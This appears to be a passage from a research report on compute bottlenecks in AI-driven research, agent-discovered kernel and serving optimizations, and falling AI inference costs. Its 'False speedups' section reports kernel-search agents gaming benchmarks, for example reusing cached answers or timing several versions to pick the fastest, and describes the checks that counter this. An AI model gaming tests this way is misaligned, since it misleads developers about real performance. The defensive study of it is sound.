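Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Their regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the listed periods cover only 25 company-years.

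Their method relies on changes in prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily use compute in place of researchers, it will more than double its compute per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio will stay the same. When companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the relationship is:

log(research compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

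The slope of this line is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the slope.

Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for errors in the data. At that elasticity, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much of it per researcher. Labor could then largely replace experimental compute, and r would only need to exceed 1.

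The second model replaces research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. This is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Compute got much cheaper over the period, but frontier runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that labor was a poor substitute for them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

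In that case research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model's main variable, the number of near-frontier experiments, is therefore constant across the data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A different constant share would give the same elasticity, but a share that changed over time would alter it. Staff numbers include operations and product staff, many wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips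 that each company used is partly guesswork.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks preserve the contrast between the models. Using only data from 2020 onward gives elasticities of 1.49 and −0.77, and using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, gives 2.30 and −0.01. But when they adjust the price of compute in the first model, the elasticity falls to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 makes compute and labor complements. At 0.89, the ceiling would be around 300 with equal weights, and the standard error of 0.10 does not exclude an elasticity of 1.

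Whitfill and Wu note that if the first model were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the result, but the result changes completely. This is weaker evidence for the second model than it seems, because they calculated research compute from training compute. Adding training compute would probably shift the estimate even if the first model were true. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described the findings as inconclusive.

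### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The second model would be more accurate if researchers could discover important methods only in large training runs. *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. In runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to predict text equally accurately. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, near the largest scale the study considered, gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size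 and the amount of training data.

If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from using a few good ideas in larger and larger runs. Estimates of r would then be too high, because they count gains from additional training compute as the work of researchers.

However, the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure of 20,000 extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which might depend less on scale. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r. He is unsure of the net effect but now considers an explosion less likely than he did before.

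Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it would at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas seem useless until models are large. Training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

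Small tests can still reveal a trend. Extending a straight line through the two Transformer measurements on logarithmic axes gives a roughly 14,000-fold advantage at 10²³ operations, even though the larger test used less than a three-millionth of that compute. But a 10% error in the slope would nearly halve or double the prediction. Developers can therefore use extrapolation to choose which ideas deserve a large run, but they still need to do the large run.

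Most serving improvements avoid this problem. A developer can test a faster kernel or a new way of storing the cache by running the finished model at full size, without training anything. A shortage of experiments would therefore slow the search for better models much more than the search for faster serving.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas an explosion would multiply labor by many orders of magnitude. Studies of longer periods also find values of ρ closer to zero. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that businesses need time to reorganize production around whichever input has become plentiful. A factory whose workforce suddenly doubles may take years to adapt, but fast-thinking agents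 might reorganize a research program in days.

The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median estimate was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Very good researchers may get more out of the same chips by designing better tests and stopping unpromising ones early.

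Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Because he infers ρ from a judgment about the ceiling, his estimate is not independent evidence about the ceiling. He thinks values in this range make little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the table above shows a threefold difference in pace, between 32 and 10.4, after only three orders of magnitude.

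Some historical evidence supports his view. A commenter on the essay estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labor had grown by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labor should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Davidson accepted this as an objection to the simple model, but thought it was weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown in the same way.

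Tests of whether AI agents can get by with fewer experiments have had mixed results so far. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that plans how to distribute its research effort. The agent scored higher overall than another research agent, AutoResearch, on a set of tasks in systems and code optimization, and it used fewer rounds of implementing, testing and analyzing an idea. But the comparison gave both agents the same number of tokens, not the same chip time, so it does not show how much experimental compute the planning saved.

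*MLS-Bench* (2026) tests the reply more directly. In its standard setting for language-model training, an agent gets three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a separate test on five tasks, five agents could divide the compute of the first two runs among experiments of any size. Their scores generally fell, even though they could still have chosen two full runs. The paper concludes that the agents were poor at choosing informative experiments and at judging which results would hold at larger scale. It appeared in May 2026, so it does not cover the strongest current models.

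Agents do not always use the resources they have, and more chips would not have fixed two of the projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In one, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two. In the other, the agent finished with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent, and a panel of AI reviewers recommended rejecting its paper.

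*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that coding agents scored higher in runs that used more of their compute budget. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself. In the 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget, agents still carried out all 40 permitted experiments, but with methods that needed less compute. This fits the idea that larger experiments are more informative. But no one assigned the runs to high or low compute use, and an agent may use more compute when its search is already going well.

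### Holding the frontier fixed

Better algorithms also let a developer run more experiments with the same compute. If a training method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the developer can run twice as many experiments at that capability. Davidson argues that this undermines the objection, because the number of experiments then grows along with the number of agents.

More efficient algorithms don't let a developer run more experiments if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training run. Suppose the largest run uses all of the developer's training chips, and a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute. A more efficient algorithm makes the frontier model better, but each experiment still takes the same amount of chip time, so the developer can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

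Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments fell because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. But on Ho's account of scale, the larger runs may themselves have produced much of the measured progress. If so, steady progress does not show that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments.

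A developer could also pause improvements to its frontier model and use each gain in training efficiency to reach the same capability with less compute. Both its experiments and its agents would then need less compute to run. Later, it could use the larger workforce of agents to develop a stronger model.

This strategy suits the view that the loop works by increasing the number of agents, but it pauses the loop that works by improving the models. It also delays the capability growth that Tadepalli's model requires. The developer would not discover methods that work only in larger models.

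### When faster serving makes experiments cheaper

If an improvement makes labor and experiments cheaper at the same rate, its effect on the pace doesn't depend on how well one can replace the other, because doubling both inputs in the formula doubles the pace at any value of ρ. But if the two are complements and one gets cheaper more slowly, that one determines the long-run pace.

A speedup that applies only to serving helps research agents more than it helps training experiments. In an ordinary training experiment the model generates no text, so speculative decoding and better management of the KV cache do not help. Faster kernels and lower-precision number formats may partly carry over to training, but training also needs extra calculations to adjust the weights, and engineers have to optimize those separately.

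Other experiments consist mostly of inference, such as running a finished model on a benchmark, comparing prompts or tools for agents, or having a model write training data. Cheaper inference also helps with generation inside reinforcement learning. The earlier formula for training speedups gives the increase in the number of experiments, where s is now inference's share of experimental compute.

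The next table applies this to Davidson's illustration with ρ = −0.2, assuming that agents and experiments each keep their chips.

| Inference as a share of experimental compute | Experiments after serving becomes twice as efficient | Pace of progress | Ceiling with unlimited serving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.40 | 32 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.48 | 40 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 64 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 1.91 | 320 |
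| 100% | 2 | 2 | none |

At a share of 20%, faster serving hardly relieves the shortage of experiments. Even at 50%, unlimited gains in serving would only double the number of experiments. Davidson's reply therefore works for general improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms, but only to a limited degree for serving improvements.

The share of experimental compute used for inference is not public, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the composition of this compute is unclear. The share is probably low for research on architectures and the early stage of training, and much higher for research on reinforcement learning and agents. A developer could shift toward the second kind of research as inference gets cheaper, which is the sort of reorganization Jones describes. Ho raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments could drive an explosion on their own, though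 he does not know how far they could go.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, even with limited compute, software progress within a year could be worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance at about 15%. They disagree more about the arguments than about the odds, and neither bases his estimate on a measured elasticity.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

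In 2025, Whitfill and Ho proposed measuring the effect of compute on research directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes. In the spending data, companies with better ideas may also buy more compute, and random assignment would avoid this problem. Whitfill and Wu likewise planned randomized trials. Whitfill and Ho also wanted tests of how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones.

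No one appears to have published results from an experiment that randomly varies both labor and experimental compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data they would like AI companies to produce. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option would be a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

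Such a survey could show which input is scarcer today, but it could hardly measure how well one replaces the other. With equal weights, doubling labor alone raises the pace 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, 1.40-fold if it is −0.2 and 1.33-fold if it is −1, and no manager can judge progress that finely. With 100 times the labor, the pace rises 10-fold, 6-fold and 2-fold for the same three values. An informative trial therefore has to change the ratio of labor to compute greatly, which would be very hard with human staff but feasible with agents.

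Some of the tools for such a trial already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which a research agent uses a single budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them. Researchers can change only the budget and measure how much additional resources improve the results. To estimate substitution, they would also have to vary the number of agents or the amount of thinking each one does.

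*TasteVal* (2026) separates the choice of experiments from the work of running them. One agent decides what to test and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the code. The first has 40 hours on a single H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time to get the best score it can. The benchmark compares its choices with those of human experts. Repeating these tasks with 4 or 400 chip hours, and with one agent or 100, would cover the range where the values of ρ lead to clearly different outcomes. Tests of this size could not show whether an idea helps only in a frontier training run, and only a company with enough chips for such a run can find out.

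## Whether AI systems find these optimizations themselves

Research agents already find some improvements to model serving, which are easier to test than new training methods. The importance of these discoveries to the loop depends on how much they save in a working service and how much of the work the agents did. The published cases differ greatly in what the agents optimized, which baseline they had to beat, who checked the result, whether it went into production and what people contributed.

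### An agent that worked on its own company's service

Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer also known as Zhipu AI, runs its model GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. In September 2026 Tang Jie, the chief scientist for its GLM models, described how an agent running on GLM-5.3, a more expensive model, had helped engineers build this service. According to a news account, 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*, the team took two weeks to go from the first run on the new hardware to handling all of the model's traffic. Throughput for the whole service rose 3.2-fold in that time.

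The baseline was the first version that ran on these chips. The chips had limited memory and slow connections, some kernels were missing, and engineers had to work out much of the hardware's behavior for themselves. By the end, Z.ai reported hardware utilization and cost per token close to those of mainstream NVIDIA systems. Much of the gain therefore came from bringing new hardware up to a level that NVIDIA's more mature software already allows. A threefold gain soon after launch isn't unusual either, since Cloudflare got one with Kimi K2.5 within weeks.

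Z.ai made these measurements itself. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports that the company would not confirm who supplied the chips, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the comparison with NVIDIA. The evidence that the service worked at scale is stronger. Before the release, Z.ai offered the model under another name on two public platforms, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days.

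Z.ai credits the agent with three findings. One was that a decoding kernel performed the same normalization four times because of how it divided up the work. The agent removed the repetition, which made the kernel 1.71 times as fast. It took the idea from open-source kernels, whose methods it had condensed into reusable outlines.

The agent also found that the server was not transferring KV caches while it sent tokens between parts of the model, although it could have done both at once. In some cases this added more than 30% overhead. The agent traced the delay through Python and C++ code to a lock that one part of the program held for too long. After the fix, the overhead fell below 1%.

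The remaining finding concerned rounding errors. When several chips shared one long context, these errors built up as the context grew. The agent located the step that caused them by comparing the results of different ways of running the same calculation. The fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library, so outsiders can inspect it.

### From a faster kernel to a faster service

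The formula for training speedups also gives the effect of a faster kernel on the whole service, where s is the kernel's share of the total time. If we assume that Z.ai's kernel originally took 30% of the time, the faster version takes 17.5% of the original total. The other 70% stays the same, so the work takes 87.5% as long and throughput rises by about 14%.

| Kernel's share of total time | Kernel 1.15 times as fast | 1.71 times | 4.4 times | Instant |
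|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.86 | 2.50 |

The table also assumes that chip time, rather than memory, limits throughput.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the agent's part in the 3.2-fold gain. If the transfer problem had slowed all traffic by 30%, fixing it would have raised throughput by about 29%. Combined with the 14% from the kernel, that is a factor of 1.47, leaving a factor of about 2.2 for everything else. Z.ai's other changes included storing caches in a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit formats, recomputing some results instead of keeping them in memory, and running different stages of a request on separate chips. Tang says the agent analyzed bottlenecks, proposed solutions and wrote some of the code, but the news account does not separate the agent's contributions to these changes from the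 engineers'.

Small percentage gains are valuable on a large cluster. With 100,000 accelerator chips, a 14% gain is equivalent to adding 14,000 chips, and a 1% gain is equivalent to adding 1,000. At 20 agents per chip, as in this report's first worked example, a thousand agents would occupy only 50 chips. If their search made the service just 1% faster, it could quickly save more chip time than it used, though the agents would also need chips for their tests.

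### Searching for kernels automatically

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger search with far less human involvement. The researchers' system at Amazon writes kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip. They tested it on SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 real models. For each problem, the agents received a definition of the calculation in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, but no fast kernel to start from. The agents could read public code and the web.

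The search repeats the same steps for each problem:

1. A controller, which is itself a language model, reads an archive of every correct kernel found so far. It picks one to improve or asks for a new design, and writes down one direction to try.
2. Another agent follows that direction, then compiles the new kernel and runs it on a B200.
3. Ordinary software, which the agents do not control, checks the output and measures the time.
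4. If the kernel is correct, the system adds it to the archive, along with its speed and the kernel it came from.

The controller started another agent whenever a slot opened. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5, and more than a thousand sessions ran at once across all the problems.

The archive keeps slow kernels as well as fast ones because a slow design may have more potential. On one problem, a model layer in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, the best kernel ran at 9.71 times the baseline speed when the controller requested a new attention design that used more of the B200's special hardware. The first attempt ran at 1.52 times the baseline. The next agent found out why and raised it to 7.10, and another combined the new design with the best existing kernel and reached 13.97. The fastest kernel, at 27.36, descends from that first attempt, which a search that kept only the current best kernel would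 have discarded.

NVIDIA's benchmark site ran all 235 finished kernels on its own hardware and marked them correct. On the 209 problems in the benchmark's three public rankings that the team entered, the kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline, an optimized PyTorch version. This is a geometric mean, so a few extreme results do not dominate it.

The gains were largest for quantized operations, which had an average speedup of 9.19, compared with about 4 for other single operations and 3.6 for combined ones. Most combined and low-precision operations had no library kernel that used the B200's newest features, so agents had less human work to compete with. The speedup was below 1.5 on 21 problems, and on two of those the kernel was slower than the baseline. The kernels were furthest from the hardware's limit on plain matrix multiplication and complete model layers, which account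 for much of the computation in a language model.

Progress on this benchmark seems to have been fast. In April 2026, Cursor, which makes coding tools, reported on its blog that a multi-agent system had made kernels 38% faster. Qu and colleagues list that work as covering the same 235 problems. If both teams used the same baseline, the average speedup rose from 1.38 times to more than 4 times in seven months. The models and the search methods both changed in that time, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

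### Stronger baselines and working data centers

Amazon's kernels had not yet run in a serving system when Qu and colleagues published their results. The researchers plan to try this and expect a smaller gain, because serving systems already use well-tuned library kernels.

Their measured speedup depended heavily on the baseline. On Amazon's own chips, the kernels ran 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's automatic compiler. The same kernels ran 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline, mostly using the site's own timings. The gap comes from the higher clock speed of Amazon's chips, which accounts for a factor of about 1.19, and from the compiler's code, which took about 2.11 times as long to run as the benchmark's baseline.

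Kernels that experts have tuned by hand are harder to beat. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system in which agents write kernels for TPUs, the company's own AI chips. A single run on 50 tasks typically produced kernels 1.39 times as fast as those from the standard compiler. Using the fastest result from five parallel runs raised the average to 1.62 times. The kernels were faster on 34 tasks, and Wang and colleagues counted the other 16 as no change. This is reasonable because a developer would keep the old kernel in those cases. The average speedup on the 34 tasks was therefore about twofold.

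For eight kernels that engineers had already optimized, the agents' versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the unoptimized code. The engineers' versions ran 2.02 times as fast, so the agents' were only about 15% faster. If such a kernel takes 30% of a server's time, replacing it raises throughput by about 4%. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a stronger model might widen the gap.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program while other software scores each version. The system found a new rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the new rule leaves less of this capacity unused. Google tested the rule on records of past workloads and then put it into operation, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the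 company's computing resources.

The 0.7% is already a saving across the whole fleet, so it doesn't need converting from a kernel speedup to a system speedup. But the fleet runs ordinary computing as well as AI, so the figure doesn't measure the increase in AI inference. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster in a model that Google used for inference on GPUs. If attention takes 20% of inference time, that makes inference about 5% faster overall.

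### Waiting for a measurement

Early in the Amazon search, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. A kernel needs a GPU to itself while the system times it, since other work would distort the result. But the system also reserved the GPU while the code compiled and during the 12 to 15 seconds a command shell took to start, so more agents would probably just have made the queue longer.

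The team moved compilation out of the reserved time, made the shell start almost instantly and changed a few other steps. The number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold with the same GPUs and the same number of agent slots.

Qu and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate experiment, which compared their controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to develop further. With about 24 hours for each method, the controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After equal numbers of attempts, it found the faster kernel on only 15 problems, so it did not choose better than the formula.

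Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits such a search. They have not tested this by changing the number of agents, and the 3.6-fold rise came from several changes together with whatever else improved between the two measurements. Still, an optimization that only allowed more agents to run would hardly have helped this project in its early phase.

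The same bottleneck was fairly easy to remove because it came from how the system used its GPUs, not from a lack of them. AI agents monitored the system and repaired faults, with people approving the changes. A shortage of measurements can therefore be partly a software problem that research agents help solve. Once the GPUs are always busy, though, faster testing requires shorter tests or more chips.

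More tests also brought less and less improvement. The first 2% of all tested kernels produced 81% of the total gain in benchmark score, counting from each problem's first correct kernel. The benchmark's score flattens at high speeds, which exaggerates the effect somewhat.

Z.ai's engineers found that the kind of measurement also matters. An agent that learns only that throughput has dropped by 20% can't tell where the problem is. The engineers therefore gave the agent tools to check the output of individual parts, see where time was going and run small experiments. They wanted feedback to be fast and specific, because too many logs could make it harder for the agent to decide what to do next.

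### False speedups

AI agents searching for faster code can also find ways to make it look fast without doing the work. Qu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's researchers rejected 589 submissions from their own agents, or 14.5%, for this reason while developing SOL-ExecBench. They also cite a stricter re-examination of KernelBench, an older benchmark, in which the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is a slowdown.

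Some of these faults are deliberate tricks by the agent, while others are ordinary errors that a weak test misses. The first example in the table is an early case from another team, mentioned by Qu and colleagues. The rest come from the Amazon project.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel reuses an answer that the reference program left in memory | An apparent 100-fold speedup in 2025 | Confirm that every call computes its own output |
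| The kernel loses accuracy on inputs outside the test | A kernel at 5.73 times the baseline, whose rounding errors grew with the size of the input | Use other sizes, extreme values and many random inputs |
| The kernel times several versions of itself during the test and picks the fastest | Kernels for the 4-bit layer, during about a third of the search | Ban such timing and fix the choice in advance |
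| The scoring software accepts an incomplete test | A fault in Amazon's own scorer | Treat a partial run as a failure |

Correcting a false speedup can remove a small part of the measured gain or all of it. Without the banned timing runs, the kernel for the 4-bit layer fell from 25.36 to 23.88 times the baseline speed and soon recovered. Another kernel, at 1.62 times the baseline, produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format on extreme inputs. Its correct replacement ran at about 0.48, slower than the baseline. The repaired version of the kernel with the growing rounding errors ran at only 4.17, but the search built on it and eventually reached 15.20.

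Before the team could rely on its official score, each kernel had to pass eleven checks, including a test for memory errors, a rehearsal of the official evaluation and a daily audit of the agents' commands. The full robustness test took too much GPU time to run on every kernel. After an early change to the system, only 2.6% of kernels went through it, but these included about 95% of those that set a new record for their problem. Roughly 96% of the tested record-holders passed.

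These tests cannot prove that a kernel is correct for every input. Qu and colleagues looked for software that could prove this, but the tools they examined could not model some of the B200's newest operations. People can't read all the code either, since the median kernel has about 7,000 lines. Reviewers did catch some problems that automatic checks had missed. For example, they rejected a kernel that had passed every automatic check but relied on an existing library. The final kernel for that problem ran at only 0.30 times the baseline.

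Google's agents write their own tests, which gives them another opportunity to cheat. Wang and colleagues therefore lock the tests before optimization begins, so that an agent cannot later weaken them to make a bad kernel pass. The tests allow errors of roughly 1% for most tasks and up to 10% for some. These errors may be harmless in one operation but could add up over many layers. As with quantization, a developer would have to run the whole model on long tasks to find out whether its agents still complete as many.

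An undetected fault would be especially harmful in this loop. If a developer installs a faulty kernel on the servers that run its research agents, measured throughput would still improve, but every agent may do slightly worse work, including those looking for the next optimization.

### The work that people still do

In none of these cases did the agents work entirely alone.

| Case | Agents' work | People's work |
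|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's service | Found bottlenecks, proposed fixes and wrote some of the code | Set goals, built the feedback tools and reviewed high-risk changes |
| Amazon's kernel search | Chose what to try, wrote the kernels and repaired the search system | Built the first system, approved repairs and decided which kernels to submit |
| Google's TPU kernels, automatic mode | Planned, wrote, tested and tuned each kernel | Built the system and supplied the tasks and reference code |
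| AlphaEvolve | Rewrote programs over many rounds | Defined each problem and how to score solutions |

People set up the problem and decided what counted as success, while agents did most of the repeated work. Amazon's staff also watched the public rankings and assigned more agents to problems where the team was close behind the leader. The agents never saw those rankings, but the team's final position was partly due to this guidance.

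Technical advice from people seems to have mattered less. Qu and colleagues gave the agents optional reference material on kernel design, but the agents rarely opened it. Making the material compulsory had no measurable benefit in a test on 233 problems, and the resulting kernels were 1.9% slower on average. The test used an earlier version of the system, and two flaws in the test's design worked against the compulsory material.

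Z.ai's team says its models have completed some tasks that used to take senior engineers weeks. But none of the four cases includes a controlled comparison of engineers with and without agents, so it's hard to say how much AI sped up the optimizations. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks left to people eventually determine the pace. Here those tasks include deciding which problems are worth solving and approving risky changes to a live service.

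### Where the savings went

Tang says Z.ai's result is still far from true recursive self-improvement, but he thinks the smallest version of the loop has appeared, because the model improves the system that serves it. However, the agent ran on GLM-5.3, while the optimized service runs a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The work made Flash cheaper to run, but it would make copies of the agent cheaper only if the improvements carried over to GLM-5.3 or if Flash could do the agent's job. Z.ai's team also suggests that completed engineering tasks could become training data for its next model. That would contribute to a different loop, in which AI helps make better models rather than cheaper inference.

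Amazon's search is even further from a closed loop. Its agents ran on a model from Anthropic, and faster kernels for benchmark problems lower the cost of running that model only if Anthropic's servers use them. Google is better placed to close the loop because it develops the Gemini models, designs TPUs and runs its own data centers. But the capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered went back to the whole fleet, which also serves Google's other products.

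Z.ai's published figures describe a service for customers. Z.ai charges about a tenth as much for Flash as for GLM-5.3, according to Global Times. Low prices attract demand that can use up the freed capacity. The published accounts do not mention Z.ai using any of that capacity for more research agents.

The effect of a typical saving would also be hard to see. If a developer used a 14% gain in throughput entirely to run more agents, the pace of research would rise by about 7% in Davidson's illustration with ρ = −0.2. OpenAI's internal use of agent tokens grew about 22-fold in six months, so an extra 14% would be hard to detect. Even a 3.2-fold gain would raise the pace only about 1.7-fold in the same illustration.

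A developer could measure the effect from its own records. It would count the research agents before and after an optimization, keeping the model, the speed per agent and the number of chips assigned to them the same. It would then compare how long the agents took to find the next saving of similar size, allowing for later savings being harder to find. None of these cases includes such a measurement, so no one has yet shown that a saving found by AI agents led to more research agents.

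## How fast AI labor is getting cheaper and how far it can go

The loop depends more on how much the cost of AI work falls in total each year than on what individual agents discover. Prices are the best public record of that fall. Anyone can look up a model's price per token and count the tokens it uses on a test, so researchers can track the lowest cost of reaching a given score. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from about threefold to several hundredfold, mainly because the researchers measure different things over different periods.

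### Estimates from prices

In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach each benchmark score at each point in time. They counted the tokens each model used, so a model with cheap tokens but very long answers gained no advantage. The five benchmarks were a mock mathematics competition, the first three levels of FrontierMath, chess puzzles, puzzles from unfamiliar games, and GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

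Costs fell 7- to 9-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The rate of decline depended much more on how long ago a model had first reached a given performance level than on the task. On average, costs fell by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a level, but by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. One explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

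Single examples can mislead because some costs fall much faster than average. Pplware reports that an OpenAI model from January 2025 answered 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT‑5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, costs would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted an equation of this form:

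log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × score + b × time

The coefficient b gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. In the main fits, Gundlach and colleagues kept only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table shows the factor by which costs fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Models in the fit | GPQA Diamond | Mock mathematics competition |
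|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Open frontier models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Open frontier models, without hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| All open models, without hardware gains | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |

A factor below one means costs rose. The last two rows differ only in the frontier filter, which removes every newer model that costs more than an older one without scoring higher. Among the models that remain, the cost of a given score can only fall. This is the right sample for a buyer who always picks the cheapest option, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the excluded models were built for other purposes, such as fast responses. But the choice of sample strongly affects Tadepalli's results, which use the 3.2 as the main measure of efficiency growth. Using 0.85 instead would lower the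 weighted average from 0.92 to 0.25 log points a year, and the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.29.

Estimates of the rate also depend on the period they cover. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. That analysis covered April 2023 to March 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, measured the price per token. Newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per token fell faster than the price per answer. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that prices fell unusually fast in the technology's first years. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, reports that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.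 That is about 19-fold a year, but the period starts in the month ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone competed at that level.

None of these benchmarks closely resembles AI research. An online analysis used unusual machine-learning coding tasks, which are closer to AI research, and found that the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 on, a drop of about 64-fold a year. This analysis also starts with GPT-4, when that model was new and expensive.

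### What a fall in price consists of

The price of a task depends on several quantities that can all change at once:

price per task = tokens per task × (chip cost per hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour) × markup

Cheaper chips reduce the cost per chip-hour, and competition reduces the markup. Faster chips, better serving software and smaller models increase the number of tokens per chip-hour. Better training can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs for a task. If a developer switches to a model that needs a quarter of the computation per token, throughput rises about fourfold with the same serving software. The price alone cannot show whether a new model or new software lowered it.

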